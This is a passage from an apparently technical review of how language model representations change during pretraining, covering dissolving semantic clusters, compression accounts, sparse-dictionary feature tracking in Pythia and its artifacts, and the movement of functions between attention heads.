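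### Clusters by meaning that dissolve

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied a redistribution in the similarities between inputs. The theory of neural collapse predicts that a classifier trained for long enough on equally common labels will represent all inputs with the same label as one point, with every pair of points equally far apart. Nothing in this arrangement reflects the meaning of the inputs. A long text rarely occurs twice in a language model's training data, so it usually has only one observed next word, much as a classifier's training example has one label. Yet language models do represent similarities in meaning, and the researchers asked when these similarities arise.

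Their simplest artificial language combines two colors with four shapes, which gives eight labels. Each of the 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a shade such as dark red and a variant such as small circle. The correct output is the combined label, in this example "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on this language for 10,000 epochs. They computed the inner product of the last-layer representations for each pair of inputs and correlated the resulting table with two ideal tables, one that counts shared attributes and one that records only whether the labels match. Around epoch 30, the representations grouped inputs by color and shape, and for some models the correlation with the shared-attribute table was close to 1. This correlation later fell,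 while the one with the label table kept rising. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared only inputs with different labels, so the early result did not come simply from identical labels clustering together.

This collapse spreads the activations across more directions, as measured by effective rank. In the ideal early arrangement, the eight combinations vary along four directions, one for color and three for shape, and have an effective rank of 3.8. In the later arrangement, the eight points are equally separated and vary equally along seven directions, so their effective rank is 7. Inputs that share a color are no longer more similar to each other than to other inputs, but the information about color remains. A flat boundary can divide eight equally separated points into any two groups, so a linear classifier could still identify the red ones perfectly.

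Wider networks formed stronger early clusters and moved further toward equal separation, so limited space did not cause the clusters. A similar sequence appeared in a language of subjects, verbs and objects with uneven word frequencies, although some irregular similarities remained at the end. In a third language, which used nested phrases, the relevant earlier word depended on the phrase structure. Its clusters formed later and were still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, especially in networks of width 8 and 16. This language has 16 labels, and 16 equally separated points need at least 15 dimensions, so a network of width 8 cannot separate them all equally.

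A much simpler model shows the same sequence without attention or multiple layers. It adds up a learned vector for each input token, scales the sum to length 1 and computes a score for each label. The attribute "red" occurs in half of the inputs, and each of those inputs updates its vector, whereas each identifying number occurs in only one input. Zhao and colleagues prove that, from a suitable random start, the first training step moves the similarities toward the pattern of shared attributes. They also prove that the lowest possible loss requires equal separation, but this result depends on the scaling to length 1. Without the scaling, the model ends with clusters based on meaning.

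These experiments repeat the same data thousands of times, unlike most language model pretraining. Language models might therefore finish training while still in the clustered stage, long before the clusters would dissolve. Zhao and colleagues leave this question open. In their layer-by-layer results, equal separation is strongest near the output, while earlier layers can keep more of the similarity in meaning.

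Outside these toy languages, the evidence is better for the early stage than for its complete disappearance. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that broad categories emerge before fine ones, and *Hypernym Bias* reports the same order in classifiers. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu) finds that even where the representations of inputs with the same label seem to have merged into a point, the small remaining variation still reflects the structure of the inputs.

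### Fitting followed by compression

In a competing account, *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) argue that a network first fits its training data quickly and then slowly discards details it doesn't need. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A hidden layer gains information about both the inputs and the correct answers during fitting. In the later phase, called compression, its information about the inputs falls while its information about the answers stays roughly constant.

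De Mello Koch and Ghosh tested this on two tasks that produce grokking, division modulo 96 and composing permutations of five objects. A two-layer transformer fit the division training data after about 5,000 steps but generalized fully only at around 100,000. The hidden layers' information about the inputs peaked at about the time fitting ended and stopped changing when the test error vanished. On the permutation task, the information also peaked when generalization began, at around 100,000 steps. They therefore propose this information as a progress measure.

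These runs used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have caused the compression. Nanda and colleagues' transformer never generalized when trained on modular addition without weight decay, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh used different tasks and trained for a million steps. They suggest that compression is a side effect of training, and that an algorithm designed to promote it could make networks generalize sooner.

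Some language model results support the account. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about its outputs, then slowly lost information about its inputs, approaching the theoretical limit of efficient compression. A 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, expansion, but did not approach that limit. Melody Li and colleagues found a compression phase in much smaller models, which suggests that a fall in effective rank is not the same as efficient compression in the information-theoretic sense. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a model trained to fill in missing words showed mostly compression, interrupted by an expansion that the paper links to new capabilities.

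De Mello Koch and Ghosh's account predates the knowledge-graph and cluster experiments but is compatible with both. Mutual information does not depend on the axes, so a hidden state can spread over more coordinates without gaining any information about its input. The color-and-shape language shows that mutual information can also stay constant through a major change. Distinguishing all 800 inputs takes 9.6 bits and identifying one of eight labels takes 3, so discarding the identifying numbers is compression. Replacing the early clusters with equal separation is redistribution, because the ideal form of each arrangement identifies only the label and so contains 3 bits, even though the effective rank rises from 3.8 to 7.

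The claim that networks generally compress is also open to dispute. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that training does not always lead to an optimal bottleneck, and that late layers of language models retain rich information. The residual stream also tends to preserve earlier information because it is a running total of the layers' outputs. Compression is also hard to measure. A network that maps every input to a slightly different vector has, strictly speaking, lost no information, so any measured loss depends on how close two vectors must be to count as the same.

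The account's timing also makes it difficult to apply to language models. De Mello Koch and Ghosh place the start of compression at the point where training error reaches zero. A language model trained on most of its text only once never reaches that point, and in Pythia and OLMo-2 the effective rank starts to fall while the loss is still decreasing.

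## Sparse dictionary features across pretraining

Researchers have no complete list of the features in a language model, and sparse dictionaries partly substitute for one. Several groups have used these dictionaries to follow features through pretraining. Some of the results look like redistribution, with one broad feature giving way to several narrow ones. However, a dictionary can produce the same pattern even when nothing in the model has split.

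### Two meanings of feature splitting

Feature splitting usually means that a larger dictionary for the same model divides one entry, such as the one for punctuation, into several. The claim here is that the model itself changes, representing something as one feature early in training and as several later.

Suppose that at step 2,000 a model adds the same direction to its activations for every plural noun. At step 50,000 it adds one direction for plural subjects and another for plural objects. Four observations would together make a strong case that the feature had split:

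- A linear classifier can barely tell plural subjects from plural objects in the early activations, but separates them easily in the later ones.
- The shared direction fades. If it remains, the model has added narrow features and kept the broad one.
- Deleting the shared direction early in training damages predictions for both groups, while deleting one of the later directions damages predictions for only one group.
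- The result holds for dictionaries of different sizes and with different random seeds.

Punctuation would be a poor test case. Commas and question marks are different tokens, so a classifier could tell them apart even in an untrained network.

### Following one entry through 32 checkpoints

Dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint list their entries in unrelated orders, so researchers have to match them afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this step because it is a single dictionary for all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of Pythia and combined the activations as follows:

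f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b) and âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ.

Here aₜ(x) is the activation at checkpoint t, âₜ(x) is its reconstruction, Eₜ and Dₜ are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder, and b and cₜ are constants. All checkpoints share the list f(x), so entry i refers to the same feature at every checkpoint. Its direction, column i of Dₜ, can change in angle and length between checkpoints. The training loss penalizes long directions, which pushes a direction's length toward zero at checkpoints where it does not help the reconstruction. The length therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present.

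To check that measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each checkpoint to predict when an entry was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the entry's length, so longer entries tended to be easier to detect from the activations.

Most entries in crosscoders trained on a middle layer of Pythia-160M (up to 98,304 entries) and of Pythia-6.9B (32,768 entries) belonged to one of two groups. The first group exists in the randomly initialized network, drops and recovers around step 128, and then slowly decays. The second begins to form around step 1,000 and peaks at various later times. This starting point is approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

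Most features in the second group lasted, staying above a minimum length at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 percent, come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms then and lasts to the end can exceed 60 percent only slightly. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. Ge and colleagues found the same two groups in Pythia-160M models with other random seeds, in a version of GPT-2, with different text and with half as many checkpoints.

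More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. In a sample of 100 features, a language model's ratings of complexity correlated at 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance. Specific types of feature appeared in a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence from earlier in the text begins to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

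### A turning point near step 1,000

The change around step 1,000 also affects the geometry of the whole dictionary. Ge and colleagues summed the dimensionality of all entries, using the definition from the toy models of superposition. The total, as a share of the available dimensions, fell and then rose, reaching about 70 percent for the largest Pythia-160M dictionary. They conclude that the initial features are compressed to make room for the new ones. Effective rank also collapses and then expands early in Pythia's training.

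However, total dimensionality counts near-parallel features roughly as one. Ten parallel entries of equal length have a dimensionality of one tenth each, so they contribute as much as a single entry. The total therefore hardly changes if a dictionary artificially splits a feature into near-copies, but it would not reveal a real division into directions that stay close together. The total also depends on the dictionary. It was lower for Pythia-6.9B, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the limited size of that crosscoder.

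Evidence from the model's weights points to a similar date. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the final hidden state. They fitted a crosscoder to all the rows from 32 checkpoints, which required no text. For Pythia-160M, the crosscoder's dictionary had 24,576 entries.

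They combined six measures of change, including how far the entries' directions rotated and how much their lengths changed. In Pythia-160M, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1 percent of training. The score peaked in the same window for the 1B and 6.9B models and for 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia. They also trained classifiers directly on the rows to recognize 35 broad word categories, such as names of animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) at the start to 0.87 at the end, and all 35 categories were recognizable by step 1,000, so the early date does not depend on a dictionary.

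The optimizer may influence when features peak. In models with 31 million parameters, Matteo He and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the median feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warmup period had no visible effect.

Estimates of individual features' lifecycles are much less reliable than the estimated date of the overall change. With an 8,192-entry dictionary on Pythia-160M, raising the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the share of "persistent" features from 1 to 83 percent. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02 percent when Matteo He and colleagues fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward. The shares of features that persist or decay therefore depend on the dictionary's settings as well as the model.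 The researchers treat these shares as qualitative and do not claim that features split.

### Gradual formation and continuing drift

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained one SAE per checkpoint, starting each after the first from the weights of the previous one. Their method, SAE-Track, treats features at the same position in successive SAEs as the same feature. In their main example, on Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, while each later one needed at most 15 million. They justify this approach with a proof that one training step changes activations only slightly if the learning rate is small. But after the first 23,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, the checkpoints they used were 5,000 steps apart, so much larger changes could accumulate between them.

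They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related words. To measure formation, they take the 25 inputs that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint and run them through every earlier one. The progress measure is

Mᵢ(t) = (average similarity among the 25 activations) − (average similarity among activations of random inputs).

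Token-level features usually had high values from the start, which is expected because 25 occurrences of the same word share an embedding even in an untrained network. The curves for concept-level features are more informative. They began low, rose gradually and leveled off, which Xu and colleagues describe as three phases: initialization and warmup, emergence, and convergence.

The measure is defined in hindsight, like the key frequencies in the study of grokking. It shows when the inputs of a feature in the final model became similar, but it misses any feature that formed and then disappeared. It can also be misleading when all activations become nearly parallel. In one small GPT-2 model, the similarity of random inputs briefly approached 1, which pushed the progress measure close to zero for every feature.

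Many features kept changing direction after the inputs that activated them most strongly had a stable meaning. Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction during pretraining with its final direction and found that the similarity was low at first, then rose rapidly and levelled off.

Part of this movement could come from the SAE, since extra training can shift an entry even when the model stays the same. Training the SAE further on a single checkpoint would measure that effect. Xu and colleagues instead ran the tracking backward, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint, and found the same overall pattern. The order of SAE training is therefore unlikely to have caused the result, but this test doesn't measure how much movement the extra training adds.

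The crosscoder results also support the drift, using a different method. Around step 1,000, most feature directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turning point. Continued drift is therefore one of the better-supported findings in this area. This drift changes the directions of features in activation space without changing how many features there are.

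### Why broad features seem to survive

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. To match features, they recorded each dictionary entry's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and paired entries from successive checkpoints one to one to maximize the total correlation. A pair with a correlation of at least 0.5 counted as the same feature. Entries without a match counted as births or deaths.

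Features whose activity was spread over many tokens at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive to the final checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues ranked features by the entropy of their firing pattern, which is high when activity is spread out in this way. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the top quarter survived, compared with 0.6 percent of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent.

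Independently trained SAEs would show some of these deaths even if the model never changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Only 42 percent of the 32,768 entries in one SAE had a close match in the other in both encoder and decoder weights. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Many of the unmatched entries had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise.

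Small differences in how reliably SAEs recover the same features can produce large differences in apparent survival, because a feature must pass five successive matches to survive from step 1,000 to the end. If each match succeeded 42 percent of the time, only 1.3 percent of features would appear to survive, even in a model that had stopped changing. Survival rates of 43 and 0.6 percent correspond to average success rates of about 84 and 36 percent per match. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tend to appear in SAEs trained with every seed, while the rarest often appear with only one. Some or all of the survival gap could therefore come from the SAEs.

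This comparison is rough because the two studies used different activations and matching rules. The right baseline would be to match two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, using the rule that Stecher and colleagues used across checkpoints. When they repeated their analysis with other random seeds, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent, but this does not show that the same features returned.

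Stecher and colleagues also studied the longest-lived features, which they call carriers. A carrier has to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, and 73 percent of them already existed at step 1,000. This definition favors early features, since a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot qualify. When they required presence at all six checkpoints, every carrier by definition dated from step 1,000 or earlier.

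Removing all the carriers in Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of shorter-lived features at comparable positions in the hierarchy, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. Almost all the effect in Pythia-160M came from 19 carriers with no clear meaning, many of them for broken characters and text fragments. Removing the other 32, which are interpretable, had no measurable effect.

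The carriers' later drift seems to matter. Replacing the carriers' final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss in Pythia-160M by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers entirely. However, each checkpoint had its own independent SAE, so the comparison doesn't separate drift from differences between the SAEs.

### Broad features with narrower ones beneath them

Stecher and colleagues also found that many later features were active only where an existing broad feature was also active. In Pythia-160M, the broad features and those nested beneath them grew from 31 percent of active features at step 1,000 to 64 percent by the end of training. This resembles splitting, but the broad features remained. On its face, the result suggests that the model adds specialized features without dividing the general ones.

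Nesting is weak evidence even for specialization, because a very broad feature will contain many unrelated narrow ones. For example, one carrier responds to words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "If", but features nested beneath it respond to hashtags and to fragments around slashes. Stecher and colleagues examined seven broad features directly beneath this carrier and judged only three to be real specializations of its meaning.

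The method would also have difficulty recording a split. Suppose a rare feature splits into two equally common halves, and all activations are equally strong. Each half then correlates with the original at about 0.71. The one-to-one rule matches one half to the old feature and counts the other as a birth. If the feature splits into five equal parts, each correlation is about 0.45, so the matching records one death and five births.

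Stecher and colleagues excluded dictionary entries active on fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens, which removed most narrow features from the analysis. Their SAEs for Pythia-160M had 49,152 entries with 32 active at a time, so the average entry was active on only 0.065 percent of tokens. At the final checkpoint, 2,408 entries across the four layers passed the threshold, about 1 percent of the total. If a feature split into narrower ones, those would be most likely to appear among the excluded entries.

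### One feature divided across time

The crosscoders provide the most direct candidate example of feature splitting during training. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all respond to long passages with repeated text. Each exists during a different stretch of training and disappears when another replaces it.

They then searched for related entries in crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 entries. Larger dictionaries had more entries for the concept, but after step 2,000 the number active at any checkpoint was almost exactly one. The model therefore seems to have had one such feature at a time, with larger dictionaries splitting that feature's history across more entries.

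The crosscoder's design explains how this can happen. Because the list f(x) is shared, an entry has nearly the same activation pattern across inputs at every checkpoint where it is present. If the model's feature gradually begins to respond to slightly different text, one entry can no longer describe both the early and late versions accurately, and a large dictionary can use a new entry for each period. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features really refine their responses. That may be true, but it would mean that one feature changed gradually, not that it became several. They describe such cases as rare and find them mostly among features that are active often.

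### Absorption and the word "firm"

Xu and colleagues give an example that looks more like a real split. At the first checkpoint, one entry responds to the word "firm" in two senses. Three of the six listed examples mean a company, as in "oil firm", and three mean steady or solid, as in "hold firm". Between about steps 5,000 and 11,000, four of six mean a company, and at the final checkpoint all six do.

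A complete split would require a second feature for the other sense, and the example does not include one. The narrowing could also be an artifact called absorption. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion", even though it starts with L.

Absorption can result from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents the word "firm" as (1, 0) in both senses, and later in training adds (0, 1) when the word means a company, so that the company sense becomes (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for the word and the company sense must activate both at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. A single entry along (1, 1) needs a strength of only 1.41, so a penalty on total activation favors it. The dictionary then has one entry for companies and one for the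 other sense, as though the word had split, even though both senses still share the direction (1, 0) in the model.

Existing studies do not rule this out. Stecher and colleagues tested their hierarchy for absorption by checking whether nested features shared their eight strongest tokens, and 99.6 percent of links did not meet their threshold. But they linked two features only if the broad one was usually active wherever the narrow one was. Absorption stops the broad feature from activating in those places, so strongly absorbed pairs would rarely be linked.

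A classifier that doesn't use a dictionary would better test whether the model's feature for "firm" has split. It has split if the word's direction at an early checkpoint fades while separate directions for the two senses develop. If a direction for the word persists in both senses, only the dictionary's description has changed.

### Dictionaries that miss the true features

These methods all assume that dictionary entries correspond roughly to features of the model. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In some versions, certain features could be active only when a "parent" feature was. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features. In the best of the ten settings, only 3.6 percent of the features on average had a closely matching entry, although the SAEs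 reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs with a faster method, and none of them succeeded. A third of these had only 128 entries, too few to recover 256 features. No SAE in either experiment learned a clean combination of two features, although theory predicts such merging in a simpler case with one parent and one child. Absorption is therefore not the only way a dictionary can misrepresent nested features.

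In one setting with 512 dictionary entries, 5 of 20 SAEs split a true feature, meaning that more than one entry closely matched it. The features in the data were fixed, so these splits came from the dictionary alone.

The test is severe. Without nested features, about eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, and the SAEs used a basic design with ReLU and a penalty on total activation. SAE-Track uses this design, but the crosscoders and the SAEs of Stecher and colleagues do not. The low recovery rate may not carry over to language models, but it does mean that good reconstruction, which Ge and colleagues report for their crosscoders, is not enough to show that individual dictionary entries are real features.

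### Many entries for one curved feature

A dictionary can also use several entries for a feature that does not fit along a single direction. The days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle in activation space. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with more entries covered the circle with shorter arcs, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of entries.

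In a simulation with one such common feature and many simple ones, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million different features because most entries went to the common feature. The effect depends on the feature's shape, since extra entries soon stopped helping when the points also varied in their distance from the center. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real models.

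This artifact could look like splitting even if researchers kept the dictionary size fixed. If a curved feature grows stronger during training, covering it more finely reduces the loss by more, so the dictionary may use more entries for it. Several narrow entries would then replace one broad entry, even though the model still had a single feature. The artifact cannot explain the three entries for repeated text, because those replaced one another, while neighboring entries on a curve would be active at the same checkpoints.

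### Addition, merging and splitting

None of these studies establishes that one of the model's features split into several. The entries for repeated text reflect dictionary size, the "firm" example has no second half, and the nested features appeared without replacing the broad ones. There is better evidence that many features form in a burst near step 1,000, followed by more features and slow drift in the existing ones, though it comes mostly from Pythia, a single family of models.

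Some representations merge during training instead of splitting. Xu and colleagues found that different forms of a word, such as "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing", often start as separate clusters of activations and later join into one. They also found that token-level features are present from the beginning, while broader concepts form later. Early in training, then, a model has many separate word representations that could merge but few broad concepts that could split.

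SAE-Track's progress measure could be adapted to look for real feature splits. Researchers would choose two narrow features at the final checkpoint, collect the inputs that activate each most strongly, and compare similarity within and between the two groups at every earlier checkpoint. If one feature had split, the two groups would first form a single cluster distinct from other inputs, then separate. If the features had formed independently, this combined cluster would never appear. The test uses the dictionary only to choose the inputs, so a dictionary entry that changes meaning during tracking could not be mistaken for a split.

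## Functions that move between attention heads

Attention heads are easier to follow through training than dictionary features. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7, counting from zero) is in the same place in the network at every checkpoint, so researchers do not have to match it to an earlier version. They still have to determine what the head does at each checkpoint, and the available methods can give different results.

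### Assigning a function to a head

The quickest way to find which heads perform a function is to look at where each head attends. An induction head, for example, continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to produce B again. Researchers can run repeated random sequences through a model and score each head by how much attention it gives to the correct position. A high score does not show that the model's answer depends on the head.

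Researchers use ablation to test how much a model depends on a head. They replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Patching instead inserts the output that the head produced on a different input. If a head carries the information that a subject is plural, patching its output from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" should make the model more likely to predict "are" and less likely to predict "is".

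Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn both tests into percentages. Let G be the difference in log probability between "is" and "are" on the singular sentence, and G′ the same difference on the plural one. Then

necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G and sufficiency = (G − G_patched) / (G − G′).

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and G′ is −3.48. Ablating head L13H7 lowers the difference from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67 percent. Patching the head lowers the difference from 3.48 to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68 percent.

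A circuit is the smallest part of a network that reproduces the network's behavior on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from a misleading input.

Removing one component at a time can miss heads that stand in for one another. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, illustrate this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help copy "Mary" into the answer. The score margin between the two names is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as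 much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by the increase in effect. A known backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact model. They applied the method to finished models, but running it on a series of checkpoints would show when backups appear.

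### Transfer, duplication and consolidation

A change in the heads behind a function can take several forms:

- **Transfer.** One head stops performing the function and another takes over.
- **Duplication.** A second head becomes able to perform the function while the first keeps it. If both are active, each contributes part of the effect. If the second is a dormant backup, removing either head alone may do little damage, so single ablations can underestimate both.
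- **Consolidation.** Several heads share the function at first, and fewer perform it later.

Of the three, only duplication later spreads early structure across more components. Each counts as redistribution only if the model could already perform the task. Otherwise, the change in heads may be part of learning the task.

### How heads become different

Attention heads must acquire separate roles before functions can move between them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracked this process in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. It used a refined version of the local learning coefficient (LLC), the complexity measure applied earlier to toy models of superposition. The refined version varies the weights of one head and holds the rest of the network fixed, so each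 head has its own LLC curve over training.

The curves started out similar and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, and the groups matched the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads from attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, induction heads and bracket-matching heads ended with low values. Heads that memorized many common word sequences ended with high values, which makes sense because a long list takes more precision to store than a simple rule.

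Researchers can also compute the refined LLC using the loss on a different dataset. Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same value on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablations confirmed that this head was more involved in patterns with punctuation and special characters. Heads that look like duplicates on one dataset may therefore have partly different roles on another.

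The refined LLC could miss a transfer between heads because it measures how complex a head's function is, not which function it is. If two heads exchanged functions of equal complexity, both curves could stay flat. The method also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

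### New heads for the same algorithm

Tigges and colleagues carried out the first broad study of circuits throughout the pretraining of language models. They searched every released checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits that perform four simple tasks. In one task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Models do this partly with successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

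In Pythia-160M, the main successor head, L5H9, lost its successor behavior toward the end of training, just as L11H0 began to show more of it. A name-mover head, L4H6, acquired its function after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues returned to the two-name task to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. They found that Pythia-160M solves it in three steps. Induction heads detect the repeated name, a second group of heads passes this information on, and a final group promotes the other name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, the researchers removed the relevant heads' influence on the next step and measured the damage as a share of the damage from removing every head that could influence that next step. The share stayed above 70 percent for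 the final step and generally above 50 percent for the others, with no sudden shifts after the circuit had formed.

This is good evidence that the model kept the same algorithm for the name task after L4H6 dropped out. It does not apply to the change from L5H9 to L11H0, because successor heads belong to the task with years, and the researchers did not run the same test on that task. The curves for those two heads also measure how strongly each behaves like a successor head, not how much the model's answers depend on it. The function plausibly moved from L5H9 to L11H0, but no causal test was run on both heads.

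*Time Course MechInterp* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in OLMo-7B, reports that some attention heads seem to change roles during pretraining and that many inactive heads become active again. The blocks of neurons appear more stable than the heads.

### Neurons that switch to a new head

Yao and colleagues ran the causal test for subject-verb agreement on Pythia-1B and on ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Pythia-1B reached 99.0 percent accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000 and finished at 94.8 percent, so nearly all later changes in its circuit happened after it had learned the task.

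At first, L15H7 and L15H2 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head and remained so until the end, with L15H2 as a weaker second route. In all ten runs of Pythia-410M, the three most important heads at step 2,000 differed from the final three by at least one head.

The neurons that supply the information to the heads changed less than the heads did. Yao and colleagues changed a neuron's activation, measured the effect on the verb, and then repeated the test while blocking the change from passing through one chosen head. Any effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Many of the same neurons that affected the verb through L15H7 early in training did so through L13H7 later.

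The circuit also tended to consolidate. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject's position were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 percent. In most runs, this number fell after the model had learned agreement, then leveled off about halfway through training. The decline was uneven. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. These values are rough because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. In two of the smaller models, the count rose sharply when the training loss spiked.

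They also reduced the final Pythia-1B circuit by hand to 18 neurons and one head, with a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. They did this only for the last checkpoint, so the circuit's small size alone is not evidence that it shrank during training.

### Induction heads that drop out

Attention scores can make a head seem to leave a circuit when it has only moved to a different step. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its neuron blocks for each token. A head qualified if it gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as other positions. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final sets of qualifying heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

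The same overlap can result from different changes. In OLMo, the overlap with the three final heads was 0.33 because two heads joined the one early head, which kept the pattern. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads lost the pattern while new ones acquired it.

Xu then removed the heads that had stopped qualifying as induction heads. In Pythia, they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them lowered accuracy on repeated random sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, the induction score of L6H1 fell from 156 to 1, yet removing this head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, a step that induction requires.

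Xu concludes that the ability stays stable while the heads change, but the accuracies are hard to reconcile with this. Accuracy on random sequences must have been at least 10 percent when the circuits formed, because removing the early heads lowered it by 10 points. By the final checkpoint, it was only about 4 to 5 percent. Performance on this test therefore at least halved as the heads changed, though natural text might give a different result.

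### A smaller circuit for matching brackets

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the most detailed record of a changing circuit in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They tested Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure, the contrast, is the model's score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for an incorrect one. The table shows how much the contrast fell when they removed each of three heads in layer 7, using strings with two types of bracket. A negative number means the contrast rose.

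| Step | L7H4 | L7H5 | L7H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

L7H4 matters first, L7H5 becomes important by step 3,000, and only L7H2 still helps at the end. By step 32,000, the model does better without L7H4 or L7H5. A simple transfer of function would reduce an old head's effect to zero, so it does not explain why these heads become harmful. They may have taken on roles that interfere with this task, or later layers may have begun to use their output differently. L7H4 also switches from helpful to harmful and back within 4,000 steps, which does not fit a single, steady transfer.

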